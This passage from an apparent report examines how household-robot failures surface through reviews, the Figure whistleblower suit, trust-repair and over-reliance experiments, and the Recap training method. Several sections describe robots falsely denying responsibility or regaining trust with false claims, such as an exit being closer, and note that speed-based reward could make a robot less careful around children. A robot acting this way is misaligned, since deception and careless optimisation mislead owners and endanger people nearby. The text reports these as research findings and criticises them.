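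Customers often complained that a robot did not complete its task, or that it broke down or wore out. These two types of technical failure were also associated with the largest drops in star ratings. Customers were more forgiving of robots that were awkward to use. Reviews therefore give makers a reason to build robots that finish more chores and last longer, but not necessarily safer ones.

The researchers' coding scheme covered fire and harm to people or animals, but such reports were rare, and most of the safety problems involved damage to property. This is only mildly reassuring about small, light robots that stay on the floor, because one reported injury can represent many unreported ones. If one buyer in 50 writes a review, whether or not anything went wrong, then 10,000 reviews represent about 500,000 buyers. An injury rate of one buyer in 10,000 would then mean 50 injured people but,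 on average, only one review that mentioned an injury.

### Searching reviews by computer

Honig's team also trained a language model to predict whether a review describes a failure and, if so, which type. A robot maker could use a model like this to sort new reviews much faster than its staff could read them.

Rare dangers are harder to find this way than common complaints. Suppose 10 reviews in 10,000 describe a burn, and a model catches nine of them but also wrongly flags 1% of the rest. It will flag about 109 reviews, and only one in twelve of those will describe a burn. The model is still useful, because an employee can read 109 reviews in an afternoon. But a company that counted the flagged reviews without reading them would think burns were about eleven times as common as they were.

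A later study, *Perceived Failure Severity of Domestic Robots* (2025), used the language model RoBERTa for sentiment analysis of 8,306 robot vacuum cleaner reviews, estimating from the wording how positive or negative each one was. Honig and colleagues had classified the same number of vacuum reviews, so the two studies probably share their data and are not independent evidence about which failures occur.

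Sentiment is also a poor measure of danger. A customer whose robot stopped working after a month may write a furious review, which would score worse than another customer's funny story about a robot pulling a lamp off a table next to the baby. If a classification has no category for physical danger, the lamp incident might count as a navigation problem, and the results would list no hazards whether or not any occurred.

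### Who writes and who stays silent

People with very good or very bad experiences post more reviews than people with middling ones, so reviewers don't represent all buyers. Suppose 100 out of 1,000 robots break, and 10% of their owners write reviews, compared with 2% of the other 900 owners. That makes 10 reviews about broken robots and 18 about working ones, so 36% of reviewers report a breakdown even though 10% of the robots broke.

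Customer reviews could overstate or understate how often injuries happen. A parent whose child was hurt may want to warn others, or may be too busy with doctors and lawyers to write an Amazon review. Reviewers are also usually the buyers, so an injury to someone else, such as a cleaner whose foot the robot ran over, may go unreported. And many people write their reviews in the first weeks, before the parts have had time to wear out.

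Complaining is only one way to react to a failure. In *A Taxonomy of Domestic Robot Failure Outcomes* (2024), Cameron, Castle-Green and colleagues at the University of Nottingham divide the reactions into six groups, with 17 subtypes in all. They developed the list from workshops about an imagined robot that loads and unloads a dishwasher. The table applies the list to a robot that has dropped a glass.

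| Reaction | Example | What the maker or the public could learn from it |
|---|---|---|
| The user adapts | The parent dries the glasses first, or stays out of the kitchen while the robot works | Nothing |
| The user changes the robot's work | The parent no longer lets it handle glass | The maker might see a change in use, but not the reason |
| The company adapts | It retrains its staff or recalls the robot | The company must already know of the problem |
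| The user keeps people away | The toddler may no longer go near the robot | Nothing |
| The user rejects the robot | The parent runs it only under supervision, or never again | The maker might see that use has fallen |
| The user rejects the company | The parent buys from a competitor next time, or posts a bad review | Only the bad review is public |

Only one of the 17 subtypes of reaction is a public complaint. In this subtype, which the researchers call "inimical", a customer campaigns against the company through bad reviews or social media. The researchers did not measure how often people choose each reaction. But owners in the field studies routinely adapted their homes to the robot, so public complaints are probably a small minority of reactions.

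### Which failures people fear

The four Nottingham workshops took place in 2023, with nine robotics experts and 16 members of the public. Beko, an appliance maker, was a partner in the project. Participants watched a robot arm stack plastic cups, designed their own ideal dishwasher robot, and then listed what could go wrong. Each group placed its failures on a chart of likelihood and impact. The researchers converted the positions into scores from 1 to 5 and multiplied the two, so the highest possible risk score was 25. The groups came up with 44 failures, including these:

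| Imagined failure | Average risk score | Workshops that scored it |
|---|---|---|
| The robot causes emotional harm | 25.0 | 1 |
| The company does not offer enough reassurance | 23.3 | 3 |
| The robot costs too much | 23.3 | 3 |
| The company does not take responsibility for mistakes | 22.5 | 2 |
| The robot is unsafe around children or pets | 15.0 | 3 |
| The manufacturer does not gather the data it needs to improve the product | 12.0 | 1 |
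| The robot physically harms users | 8.8 | 4 |
| The robot breaks dishes | 7.3 | 4 |
| The robot stacks dishes badly | 5.0 | 1 |

Several of the highest scores went to failures by the company. Participants expected it to offer a warranty and support but make them hard to use. The failure most relevant to iterative deployment, a manufacturer not collecting the data it needs, came up in only one workshop, which was held with experts. Customers may not think to ask about it before they buy.

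Participants considered harm to children and pets as serious as harm to the user but much more likely. One had a cat that liked to climb into the dishwasher, and another expected a six-year-old to treat the robot as a toy. The field studies support this worry, since children raced their Roombas and sat on them.

These scores record what 25 people feared about a machine none of them had used, so they are not estimates of how often anything happens. Multiplying likelihood by impact also hides the worst cases. Some participants imagined the robot killing someone, which they thought extremely unlikely and extremely serious. A death with the lowest likelihood and the highest impact scores 1 × 5 = 5, the same as badly stacked dishes. A maker that used such scores to decide what to fix first could give the two equal priority.

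Participants blamed the user for only one of the 44 imagined failures. In that one, somebody leaves an item such as a phone beside the dishwasher, and the robot washes it. Some Hobbit users, by contrast, wondered whether real failures were their own fault. People may find it easier to blame the company for an imagined failure than for a real one in their own home.

### A newspaper's test of NEO

Journalists can report what a maker's advertising leaves out. In October 2025 the Wall Street Journal published a test of NEO by its technology columnist Joanna Stern. A remote operator controlled everything she saw the robot do. NEO needed about five minutes to put three items into a dishwasher and more than a minute to fetch a bottle of water from a nearby fridge.

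Shortly before pre-orders arrived in large numbers, the test showed buyers that NEO still depended heavily on people. It provided almost no evidence about how safely the AI model would do the same chores, because the model was not controlling the robot. The test is also more than a year old, and 1X has changed the robot's software substantially since.

A demonstration this short is a weak test of reliability. A robot that drops 63% of items would still load three into a dishwasher without a drop about 5% of the time (0.37³ ≈ 0.05), so three successes rule out, with 95% confidence, only drop rates above 63%. To check a claimed drop rate of 1%, a reporter would have to watch the robot load about 300 items without a drop, which would take more than eight hours at NEO's speed in the test.

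### The lawsuit against Figure

Employees see failures that customers and reporters don't. Robert Gruendel, Figure's former head of product safety, sued the company in California federal court on 21 November 2025. According to Bloomberg Law's *Figure AI Worker Sues Over Firing After Raising Safety Risks* (2025), he claims that Figure dismissed him days after he raised safety concerns with its executives.

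The blog post *‘Skull-Cracking Force’* describes the allegations in detail. Gruendel says that in impact tests Figure's F.02 robot produced more than twenty times the force at which people feel pain, and more than enough to fracture an adult's skull. He says that a malfunctioning robot punched a stainless-steel refrigerator, leaving a gash about 6 mm deep and narrowly missing an employee. Another robot allegedly came within about 60 cm of kicking someone in the head. He also accuses the company of removing a safety feature because an engineer disliked its appearance, and of scaling back a safety plan after showing it to investors.

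The complaint also alleges that Figure had no formal system for reporting incidents or tracking near misses, according to a law firm's summary, DDG's *Safety of Humanoid Robots and Whistleblower Protections* (2025). If this is true, Figure was not systematically recording near misses it could have learned from, even in its own workplace, where employees could see them.

Figure told CNBC that it had dismissed Gruendel for poor performance and that his allegations were "falsehoods" it would discredit in court. According to the complaint, he had received a raise and a favourable review only weeks before his dismissal, and the company told him at the time that the reason was a change in business direction. Figure's lawyers could point to a June 2025 post in which Gruendel praised the company's "safety-forward approach", though the post was mainly about the robot's battery.

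Figure had not responded in court when the first reports appeared. It is unclear how far the case has progressed since, so the allegations should count as one side's account. A lawsuit can produce better evidence than a review because each side can demand documents from the other and question witnesses under oath. Test reports on the F.02 could become public this way, unless the parties settle first.

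Even a verdict might not settle whether the robot was dangerous. DDG explains that California law protects employees who report what they *reasonably believe* to be a violation, so Gruendel could win even if the robot was safe. If Figure persuaded the court that it had dismissed him for another reason, he could lose even if the robot was dangerous.

### How much one accident can show

A single confirmed case proves that a failure is possible, and sometimes that is all a maker needs to know. If a robot did punch a gash into a refrigerator, robots of that design are strong enough to hurt someone, and the maker has good reason to cap their force, however rare the malfunction is.

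One case is little help, however, in estimating how often accidents happen. Suppose a fleet has worked *T* hours and had one accident, and that every accident becomes known. The 95% confidence interval for the accident rate then runs from 0.025/*T* to 5.6/*T*. For a fleet that has worked 7.3 million hours, as in the earlier example of 10,000 robots, that is between 0.003 and 0.76 accidents per million hours. The upper end is more than 200 times the lower one. If only one accident in ten becomes known, both ends are ten times higher. When the case comes from a news report, even *T* is usually unknown, because makers rarely publish how many hours their robots have worked.

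The way cases become known adds to the problem, because editors choose striking accidents. A video of a humanoid falling on a dog will spread more widely than reports of a hundred burns from a faulty charger. Someone who judged the risks by the coverage would worry too much about falling robots and too little about chargers.

### Accidents in 2026

Neither the reviews nor the Figure complaint documents an injury by an AI-driven humanoid in a private home in 2026. The reviews are from before 2022 and Gruendel left Figure in September 2025, so these sources were unlikely to cover such an injury. The humanoids that pulled off door handles in August 2026 were at a public contest.

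So few of these robots are in homes that even a thorough search that found no injuries would be weak evidence that they are safe. Suppose 20 humanoids each worked in private homes for two hours a day all year, or 14,600 hours in total, and seriously injured someone once every 10,000 hours, a hundred times the rate assumed for the larger fleet. They would injure one or two people in the year. If one injury in ten led to a public report, the chance of no reports would be e^(−0.146), or 86%.

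When a first accident becomes public, engineers will be able to recreate it in a laboratory if the report specifies which software the robot was running, what it was holding, and whether the AI model or a remote operator was in control. Without these details, it may be impossible to tell whether the AI was at fault.

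## Experiments on trust after a robot makes mistakes

When a robot drops a glass, the owner's reaction affects whether the maker hears about later mistakes. A parent might ban the robot from the kitchen, watch it more closely, or accept its apology and leave it unattended. Reviews and interviews describe such reactions but cannot easily show what caused them. In an experiment, researchers can make the same robot fail in front of some people and succeed in front of others, then compare how much each group trusts it.

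### Three ways to measure trust

In *I Don't Believe You*, Sebo, Krishnamurthi and Scassellati (2019) define trust as a willingness to be "vulnerable to the actions of another party" because one expects that party to do something important, whether or not one can monitor it. By this definition, a parent trusts a robot if she lets it handle glasses unsupervised while her child plays on the floor.

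Researchers can only measure this willingness indirectly. Many use questionnaires that ask how reliable or competent the robot seems. Others observe whether people hand over control. *Effect of Robot Performance on Human–Robot Trust in Time-Critical Situations* (Robinette, Howard and Wagner, 2017) describes a study by Desai and colleagues of how a robot's reliability affects an operator's decision to interrupt it while it works on its own. A third measure is compliance, or whether people do what the robot tells them.

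People's self-reported trust in a robot sometimes matches their behavior. Robinette and colleagues asked people online to find their way out of a virtual maze twice, with or without a guide robot. When the robot guided them badly, self-reported trust fell by 53%. People's answers correlated closely with their decisions to use the robot (0.745, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect match).

In other experiments, people's ratings of a robot did not match their behaviour. Salem, Lakatos and colleagues (2015), in *Towards Safe and Trustworthy Social Robots*, found that people rated a faulty home robot as less trustworthy than a working one but were just as willing to follow its instructions. A maker that only surveyed its customers might therefore wrongly believe they had become more careful.

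### How trust falls and recovers

A single failure can noticeably reduce trust. In *Oops, I Did It Again (But I Know It)* (Tabatabaei, Kostakos and Johal, 2026), 54 people each solved six puzzles with a one-armed robot that the researchers had programmed to fail in three of them. On a scale from 1 to 7, trust averaged 6.66 after a first puzzle without failures and 5.69 after the first failure. Later failures caused no further significant drop.

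The researchers also tested whether three failures of the same kind do less damage than three different ones. Their abstract suggests that they do, but the statistical tests showed no significant effect on trust. People did rate the robot as less intelligent after two different failures than after two identical ones, but the difference disappeared by the third failure. Only 18 people saw the same failure three times, so the experiment could easily have missed a real effect on trust.

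Early failures seem to damage trust the most. Sebo and colleagues cite two studies in which failures at the start of an interaction harmed trust more than later ones. Tabatabaei and colleagues describe an experiment by Nesset and colleagues in which trust also fell most sharply after the first failure. This is a problem for iterative deployment, because a new robot fails most often in its first months, when each failure probably reduces trust the most.

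Trust can also recover without an apology. In *Impact of Different Failures on a Robot's Perceived Reliability*, Violette, Wu and colleagues (2026) showed 326 people online videos of a robot arm that was supposed to put a plastic water bottle in the trash. Before each video, participants bet $2 of their payment on either the robot or a coin toss and said how confident they were. The researchers combined the two answers into a score from −5 (very confident in the coin toss) to +5 (very confident in the robot).

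The first video showed a success, a failure, or a failure followed immediately by a success. There were three types of failure. In a *slip*, the robot has the right plan but carries it out badly. In a *lapse*, it loses track of the plan. In a *mistake*, it carries out the wrong plan. The table shows how the score changed after this video.

| What the robot did | Kind of failure | Change if the video ended there | Change if the robot then succeeded |
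|---|---|---|---|
| Pushed the bottle because its gripper stayed closed | Slip | −3.40 | +0.23 |
| Froze for 15 seconds and gave up | Lapse | −2.46 | +1.60 |
| Put a marker in a mug | Mistake | −1.68 | +1.13 |
| Put a stapler in the trash | Mistake | −0.67 | +0.61 |
| Put a reusable thermos in the trash | Mistake | +0.19 | +1.93 |

People who saw only a success raised their score by 1.31. Of the kinds of failure, mistakes lowered the score least on average, but the evidence for a difference between the kinds is weak. After correction for multiple tests, the p-value was 0.068, just above the researchers' threshold of 0.05.

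The evidence that trust recovers is stronger. All participants then watched two more successes, after which 95% of them bet on the robot with a confidence of at least 3 out of 5. People whose first video had ended in failure still scored slightly lower, averaging 3.88 compared with 4.58 for the others.

Betting on the robot again was reasonable. Under Laplace's rule of succession, the estimated chance of another success is (successes + 1) / (attempts + 2). After one failure and two successes, that is 3/5, or 60%, which is better than a coin toss. But two successes are poor evidence that a fault has gone away, because a robot that drops one glass in five will put away two in a row 64% of the time.

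### Clumsy robots and dangerous robots

People may lose more trust in a clumsy robot than in a dangerous one. Of those who saw the robot throw away the thermos and leave the bottle on the table, 42% thought it had succeeded. The robot had moved smoothly and put something in the trash. If owners judge robots the way these viewers did, they could worry more about one that fumbles with a towel than one that smoothly sets a plastic bowl on a hot stove.

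Mistakes can damage trust more when they are visibly dangerous. Tabatabaei and colleagues cite a study by Garcia and colleagues in which trust in robots moving around people fell more when a robot came too close to someone than when it stopped abruptly or took a corner badly. An owner might therefore react strongly to an arm swinging past her face, but hardly notice a pan handle the robot has left sticking out over the edge of the stove.

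Reliability still matters a great deal for trust. *Agent-Based Simulation of Trust Development in Human-Robot Teams* (2026) reports results from a meta-analysis, which combines the findings of many studies. The correlation with trust was 0.60 for a robot's reliability, 0.45 for its transparency and 0.22 for a person's general tendency to trust. An earlier meta-analysis of 11 papers, which Robinette and colleagues cite, found a weaker correlation for performance, 0.34, but also ranked it first.

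Trust can grow even when the robot does not improve. Tabatabaei and colleagues summarise a study by Alzahrani and colleagues in which people met a small humanoid robot over several sessions. The robot made errors at a constant rate, but people reported trusting it more over time. They may have learned to predict its errors, which would be useful, or just got used to them. A maker therefore cannot treat rising trust as evidence that its updates have made the robot safer.

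### Apologies, denials, explanations and promises

*Trust repair* is what a robot or its maker does to restore trust after a failure. *Rethinking Trust Repair in Human-Robot Interaction* (2023) names four common verbal strategies. After dropping a glass, a robot might use them like this:

- **Apology:** "I'm sorry I dropped the glass." The robot accepts responsibility and expresses regret, which may encourage forgiveness.
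- **Denial:** "I didn't drop it." The robot rejects responsibility.
- **Explanation:** "The glass was wet and my grip was too weak." The robot gives a cause, so the owner can better judge what to expect.
- **Promise:** "I'll hold wet glasses more firmly next time." The robot commits itself to doing better.

A robot's message after a mistake often combines several ways of restoring trust. In *Modeling Trust Dynamics in Robot-Assisted Delivery* (2025), a robot that had made a wrong delivery said that a smudge on its cameras had confused it, and that a staff member had cleaned the lens so the error would not happen again. If such a message restores trust, it is hard to tell whether the explanation, the repair or the promise was responsible.

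### Incompetence and broken promises

The right response may depend on why people think the robot failed. Sebo and colleagues distinguish failures of *competence*, where the robot lacks the necessary skill, from failures of *integrity*, where it violates a principle. Dropping a glass is usually a failure of competence. If a robot entered a bedroom after promising to stay out, the owner might see that as a failure of integrity.

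In one experiment, 82 people played a shooting game against a small humanoid robot. The robot promised not to use a power-up that would immobilise the player's spaceship for 15 seconds, then used it. It told some players that it had hit the wrong button, and with others it celebrated. After the round, it either apologised or denied what it had done. In the next round, players could immobilise the robot in return.

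| How the robot presented the broken promise | Players who retaliated after an apology | Players who retaliated after a denial |
|---|---|---|
| As an error (competence) | 14% | 29% |
| As deliberate (integrity) | 30% | 60% |

An apology for an apparent error led to the least retaliation. Players gave an average trust rating of 3.54 out of 7 after this apology, compared with 2.73 after a denial of the same error.

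Players who heard a denial after a deliberate violation retaliated most often, but their trust ratings did not differ significantly from the other groups'. The researchers suggest that retaliation was an immediate reaction, while players filled in the questionnaire later, when they were calmer. Presenting the violation as deliberate increased retaliation only at the first opportunity to retaliate. Similarly, an owner's anger right after a failure may not reliably predict how she will use the robot the following week.

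Denial is a bad choice for a home robot even where it might protect trust. Sebo and colleagues warn that a robot that falsely denies responsibility can mislead people about its abilities. An owner who blames the glass also has no reason to tell the maker that the robot's grip is too weak. Denials may not even protect trust. *WSM-Aware HRI* (2026) reports that in some experiments they did worse than making no attempt to repair trust.

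### When should a robot apologise?

*Timing is Key for Robot Trust Repair* (Robinette, Howard and Wagner, 2015) describes an experiment on the timing of trust repair in a simulated office. A robot led participants to a meeting room, either directly or by a roundabout route. Then a fire alarm went off, and they had 30 seconds to get out. The robot pointed to an unmarked exit, but participants could also follow the signs to another one. When the robot made no attempt to repair trust, 71% followed it if it had taken the direct route, but only 24% did if it had taken the roundabout one.

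An apology or promise immediately after the detour did not significantly increase the share of people who followed the robot. When the robot apologised or made a promise during the emergency instead, about as many people followed it as followed the efficient robot. The evidence on timing is stronger for promises, because early and late apologies did not differ significantly. The analysis covered 319 people and excluded anyone who could not remember the robot's message, so the effect on everyone who saw a message was probably smaller.

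The robot could also regain people's trust by telling them that its exit was closer, although the two exits were about equally far away. People relied on the robot again without checking the claim, though it was no more reliable than before. Similarly, a household robot that said "I'll be careful this time" before picking up a glass might persuade a parent to leave the room, even if its software had not changed since the last accident.

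### Three strikes

Trust becomes harder to repair when a robot keeps making mistakes. Connor Esterwood and Lionel Robert had 240 people work with a robot that made three mistakes and responded with an apology, a denial, an explanation or a promise. According to the University of Michigan's *Robot* (2023), none of these responses had fully restored the robot's trustworthiness by the third mistake.

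The repair may still have helped, because an apology can restore some trust without restoring all of it. *When Robots Say No* (2025) adds that if a robot keeps failing, trust may not have time to recover between failures. An owner whose robot drops a glass every day has little chance to regain confidence in it, however well it apologises. The bettors in the video experiment, by contrast, saw two successes in a row after the failure.

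*Impact of Robot Facial-Audio Expressions on Human Robot Trust Dynamics* (2025), which used tasks modelled on construction work, also found that people's belief in the robot's reliability recovered only partly after an apology with facial and audio expressions, although they felt better about the interaction. People became less willing to give the robot more work after as few as two errors. People who were pessimistic about the robot cared more about seeing it correct the problem than about its expressions.

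Promises are especially risky when the robot may fail again. Tabatabaei and colleagues describe an experiment in which a promise to do better raised trust more than an explanation did, and another in which breaking such a promise did more harm than saying nothing. A maker can rarely be sure that retraining has fixed a fault in a learned model. The robot should therefore promise improvement only after engineers have tested a correction, and otherwise admit that it may repeat the mistake.

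### Admitting that something went wrong

A robot can only apologise for a failure it has detected. In the puzzle experiment, Tabatabaei and colleagues compared three responses. In the first, the robot carried on as if nothing had happened. In the second, it apologised, said that something might have gone wrong and asked the person to fix it if necessary. In the third, it apologised, named the problem and corrected it.

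Both kinds of admission led to higher trust than silence when the robot had failed to grasp a piece or put it in the wrong place. Neither kind made a difference after a 15-second freeze, perhaps because the robot had already recovered.

The vague and precise admissions did not differ significantly in their effect on trust. If this also holds in homes, a robot does not need a full diagnosis before it admits a possible mistake. Saying "I may have put something in the wrong place" could prompt the owner to find the plastic bowl on the stove before anyone turns on the heat. But the experiment cannot separate the effect of the admission from that of the apology, and frequent false alarms would probably make people lose patience.

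### Why the results conflict

Some of the contradictions arise because the experiments compared apologies with different responses. Sebo and colleagues compared apologies with denials and had no group in which the robot stayed silent. In the fire simulation, Robinette and colleagues compared apologies with silence. If denial makes people angrier, an immediate apology that has the same effect in both experiments can look effective compared with denial but useless compared with silence.

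Experiments also use different standards for success. If a failure lowers trust from 6 to 4 and an apology raises it to 5, the apology counts as a success when compared with silence but as a failure when the standard is full recovery. The puzzle experiment used the first standard, and the "three strikes" experiment is known mainly for using the second.

The experiments also differ in the kind and number of failures and in the outcome measured. A maker should therefore be wary of general claims that apologies work. It would learn more by testing its own messages on people who have just seen its robot drop something.

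### People who follow a faulty robot

*Over-reliance* means following or depending on a robot more than its reliability warrants. Salem's team studied it in a house that the University of Hertfordshire uses for robot research. Forty people came, one at a time, supposedly to have lunch with a friend, but the friend was out and a robot received them. The robot worked properly in one condition, while in the other it carried out people's choices incorrectly and sometimes drove in the wrong direction.

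The robot then made four odd requests. It asked the visitor to throw away the friend's unopened letters, pour orange juice into a plant, pick up the friend's laptop, and log in with a password it provided. Most people did what it asked, whether or not they had seen the robot fail. Salem, Lakatos and colleagues reported in *Would You Trust a (Faulty) Robot?* that compliance depended more on the request, for example on whether its effects could be undone.

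Salem and colleagues asked the 40 participants for their reasons and classified the answers of 26 as "autopilot mode", meaning that they had simply followed instructions. One participant said that people trust a robot's programmers to have made it do the right thing. A buyer might similarly assume that a company would not sell a robot that was unsafe near children.

In the best-known experiment on over-reliance, described in Georgia Tech's *In Emergencies, Should You Trust a Robot?*, a robot labelled "Emergency Guide Robot" led volunteers to a conference room. With some volunteers, it first went into the wrong room and drove in circles. While the volunteers were reading an article behind a closed door, artificial smoke filled the hallway and an alarm sounded. The robot then pointed to an exit at the back of the building, away from the marked doorway they had come in through.

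*Overtrust of robots in emergency evacuation scenarios* (2016), by Robinette, Wenchen Li and colleagues, reports that all 26 participants in the main experiment followed the robot, although half had seen it perform poorly minutes earlier. That half was only 13 people, which leaves some uncertainty. If about 21% of people who had seen the robot fail would refuse to follow it, there would still be about a 5% chance that all 13 followed. Even so, the result is very different from that of the fire simulation, in which only 24% followed the robot after its detour.

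The researchers also had the robot point to a dark room with no visible exit, and most people still did not leave the way they had come in. Georgia Tech reports that people began to question the robot only when it made obvious errors during the emergency itself, and even then some followed it. They apparently did not treat its failure in a different task a few minutes earlier as a warning. A parent who has seen the robot fold towels badly may likewise not think of this when it picks up a knife.

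### Were the participants just being polite?

People in experiments often try to do what they think the researcher wants, which psychologists call a *demand effect*. In the Hertfordshire experiment, eight of the 40 participants referred to the experiment when they explained why they had complied. Salem and colleagues suspect the real number was higher, because they did not ask about it directly. Some participants also saw the robot as an extension of the researcher.

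According to The Christian Science Monitor's *Why do people trust robot rescuers more than humans?*, the evacuation team considered similar explanations: participants may have known they were in no real danger, wanted to be polite, or thought they had to follow the robot to complete the experiment. Anyone who believed the smoke was harmless took no risk by following the robot, so their behaviour shows little about what they would do in a burning building.

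Later work found that people obeyed robots less. *Robot-Guided Evacuation as a Paradigm for Human-Robot Interaction Research* (Wagner, 2021) describes a virtual experiment that varied whether the robot had made an earlier mistake and whether a crowd ran the other way. Some participants were led all the way to the exit by one robot, while others met a series of robots that each pointed them to the next robot.

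| Situation | Followed a robot that led all the way | Followed robots that pointed the way |
|---|---|---|
| No mistake, no crowd | 75% | 27% |
| Earlier mistake, no crowd | 60% | 19% |
| No mistake, crowd ran the other way | 45% | 2% |
| Earlier mistake, crowd ran the other way | Under 12% | 3% |

When the robot led all the way, the crowd did more than the robot's earlier mistake to reduce the share of people who followed it. Someone alone at home with a robot has no crowd to suggest that the robot might be wrong. But the table also shows that over-reliance is not automatic, since the same mistake had very different effects in different situations. Wagner adds that physical experiments have only partly confirmed his team's simulations, and that people's movements often conflict with what they say about their own behaviour.

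Demand effects probably explain some of the obedience in both physical experiments. An owner at home has no researcher to please and would have little reason to pour juice into her own plants. But she may still assume that someone competent has checked the robot, and that assumption makes over-reliance dangerous.

### Half an hour with somebody else's robot

All of these experiments were short. The six puzzles took about 30 minutes, and the bettors watched three videos of an arm that a person was secretly controlling. Trust in a household robot develops over months. None of these experiments can show what would happen if a robot worked correctly for two years and then made one severe mistake, a question that Salem and colleagues raise.

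The stakes were also low. A bettor could lose $2 on a bet, and Tabatabaei and colleagues deliberately chose failures that could not harm the user or damage any object. Watching broken glass land near one's own child would probably reduce trust more than seeing a triangle in the wrong part of a puzzle. But an owner who has paid $20,000 may be reluctant to admit that the purchase was a mistake, so it is hard to predict whether owners would forgive more or less than these participants did.

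Many of the participants were students or other young adults. No one in the puzzle experiment was over 39, and the average age in the shooting game was about 21. Older people who rely on a robot for help may have fewer alternatives when it fails, so they may keep using it even if they no longer trust it.

The experiments also tend to test failures that people notice. In pilot tests for the maze, Robinette and colleagues tried a robot that searched everywhere except near the exit, and some people followed it for more than 15 minutes. Others watched a robot hit a wall repeatedly and did not realise it had failed. The researchers dropped these behaviours from the experiment, which made sense because they were measuring reactions to failure. In a home, such failures could continue for months without reducing people's trust in the robot or being reported.

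### How trust could affect incident reports

*What Can Robots Teach Us About Trust and Reliance?* (2025) uses the term *trust calibration* for matching people's trust to what a robot can do. Too little trust leads to disuse and too much leads to misuse. Both probably also reduce incident reports, because owners who have lost trust stop using the robot and those who trust it too much stop watching it. This is an inference, since none of these experiments measured whether people reported failures to the robot's maker.

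The example below compares three groups of 1,000 owners over one month. The robots are identical, and each has one hazardous failure per 100 hours of use. Owners report 20% of the failures they see. The hours of use and the shares of failures seen are assumptions.

| | Too little trust | Well-calibrated trust | Too much trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hours of use per owner | 5 | 60 | 60 |
| Hazardous failures | 50 | 600 | 600 |
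| Share that owners see | 80% | 50% | 5% |
| Reports to the maker | 8 | 60 | 6 |
| Failures without a report | 42 | 540 | 594 |

The maker receives almost the same number of reports from the most distrustful owners as from the most trusting ones, although the trusting owners' robots have twelve times as many failures. Dividing the reports by hours of use makes the comparison even more misleading. The distrustful group sends 1.6 reports per 1,000 robot-hours and the trusting group 0.1, so the robots in trusting homes seem 16 times as safe, even though all the robots are equally likely to fail in any given hour.

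Too much trust in a robot is a problem for both learning and safety, while too little is mainly a problem for learning, because an unused robot doesn't hurt anyone. A maker that wants to avoid injuries should therefore worry more about owners who have stopped paying attention than about those who complain.

Distrust is less certain to stop an owner from reporting problems right after a failure. An angry owner may write to the company before she gives up on the robot, so a loss of trust could produce one detailed report and then none. The company should ask for details at once, while she still remembers what the robot was holding and where the child was.

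A robot's attempt to regain its owner's trust after a mistake could make her more or less likely to report the mistake. If the robot admits that it may have made a mistake, she is more likely to notice it. If it adds that this won't happen again, she may assume that the maker already knows and is working on a fix. A better message would admit the mistake, tell her whether the maker has received a record of it, and offer to send one if not. The maker could test this by randomly assigning different messages to homes and comparing the number of reports.

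The maker could also measure directly how often owners report faults by planting harmless ones in the homes of owners who agree to this. For example, the robot might occasionally put a towel in the wrong drawer. If owners reported 16 out of 200 planted faults, the estimated reporting rate would be 8%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 5% to 13%. Owners would probably report a broken glass more often than a misplaced towel, so the maker would need separate estimates for different kinds of failure. It could not safely plant hazardous faults, and it would still depend on the robot's records for those that happen in an empty room.

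## What robots record about their own failures

If a robot drops a glass in an empty room and picks it up again, its sensor recordings are the only evidence. Such recordings could reveal failures that owners never report. But someone has to find the few dangerous moments among many thousands of ordinary ones, and families often have the most reason to keep the most useful recordings private.

### Harms that leave no trace

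A household robot constantly measures the positions of its joints and the effort of its motors, while its cameras film the room. Software can use these data to recognise a collision, a fall, an emergency stop or an object slipping out of its hand. The maker can also log which software version was running and when a remote operator took over. Apart from the video, these records take up little storage.

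Some harms would still be missing from the record:

| What happens | What the robot could record | What would be missing |
|---|---|---|
| A glass lands on the rug | The fingers suddenly close on nothing | The child, if she was behind the robot |
| The robot leaves a gas tap slightly open | A completed chore | The gas |
| It wipes a chopping board with a cloth that has touched raw chicken | A board that looks clean | The bacteria |
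| It puts a cracked glass in the cupboard | A glass in the right place | The cut lip a week later |
| It moves tablets from a high shelf to a low one | A tidy shelf | The toddler who finds them the next day |

Only the dropped glass looks like a failure at the time. In the other four cases the robot finishes its chore normally, and the harm comes later or in a form its sensors cannot detect. A gas sensor would help with the tap, but no extra sensor would help with the tablets, because the robot would have to understand why a tidy shelf was dangerous.

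A remote operator might understand this and put the tablets back. But 1X's operators mostly see the robot while they are steering it, and they would have to watch it work alone to observe the AI model's own failures. A takeover partway through a chore is more informative, because it marks when a person thought the robot was going wrong.

### How a robot learns from its own attempts

Engineers can use such takeovers for training. Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025), in *π*0.6*, describe a method called Recap, which the American company Physical Intelligence developed for vision-language-action models. It starts with a model that has already learned from demonstrations and works like this:

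1. The robot attempts a chore hundreds of times, and people mark each attempt as a success or a failure. During some attempts, an expert watches and takes over when the robot makes a mistake.
2. A separate model, the *value function*, learns to estimate from the camera images how many steps remain until the chore is done. It gives very low values to situations that tend to end in failure.
3. The value function then rates each movement by whether it brought the robot closer to finishing than expected. This rating is the movement's *advantage*.
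4. The robot's model trains on all the attempts, good and bad, with each movement labelled "positive" or "negative" according to its advantage. The expert's corrections always count as positive.
5. When the robot goes back to work, its model receives the label "positive" as part of its instructions, so it produces the kind of movement that carried this label in training.

Engineers can repeat the whole cycle with new attempts. In symbols, the advantage of a stretch of *N* steps is

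*A* = *V*(after) − *V*(before) − *N*

where *V* is minus the expected number of remaining steps. Suppose a robot is folding a towel and has 60 steps to go. If it has 40 to go ten steps later, the advantage is −40 + 60 − 10 = 10. If the towel slips and it now has 80 to go, the advantage is −80 + 60 − 10 = −30. With a threshold of zero, the first stretch would get a positive label and the second a negative one.

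The method worked well on chores that take several minutes. Training on the robot's own attempts and the corrections more than doubled its hourly output at making espresso and at a difficult laundry task, and cut the failure rate on both by about half. The company also ran the robot for 13 hours making espresso, and for more than two hours folding unfamiliar laundry in a home new to it.

The experiment closest to what makers promise to do with failures in homes had a robot fold a T-shirt with the collar facing up. The researchers laid the shirt out in a way that often made the earlier model fold it wrongly. After two rounds of 600 attempts each, with no human corrections, the robot succeeded 97% of the time. A maker that knows about a specific failure and can recreate it therefore has a good chance of making it much rarer.

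### Better at chores, but not necessarily safer

Recap rewards finishing a chore quickly. The robot loses one point for each step and a large number of points at the end if the attempt fails, and nothing else affects its score. A robot that stops for 50 steps while a toddler walks past loses 50 points that it would have kept by reaching over her head with a glass and finishing on time. Training of this kind could therefore make a robot faster and more reliable at putting away glasses but less cautious around children.

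A robot maker can reduce this problem by changing what counts as success. In the espresso task, the researchers counted spilled coffee or a dropped filter holder as a failure. A maker could likewise count any attempt with a near miss as a failure, provided the person marking the attempts noticed the near miss.

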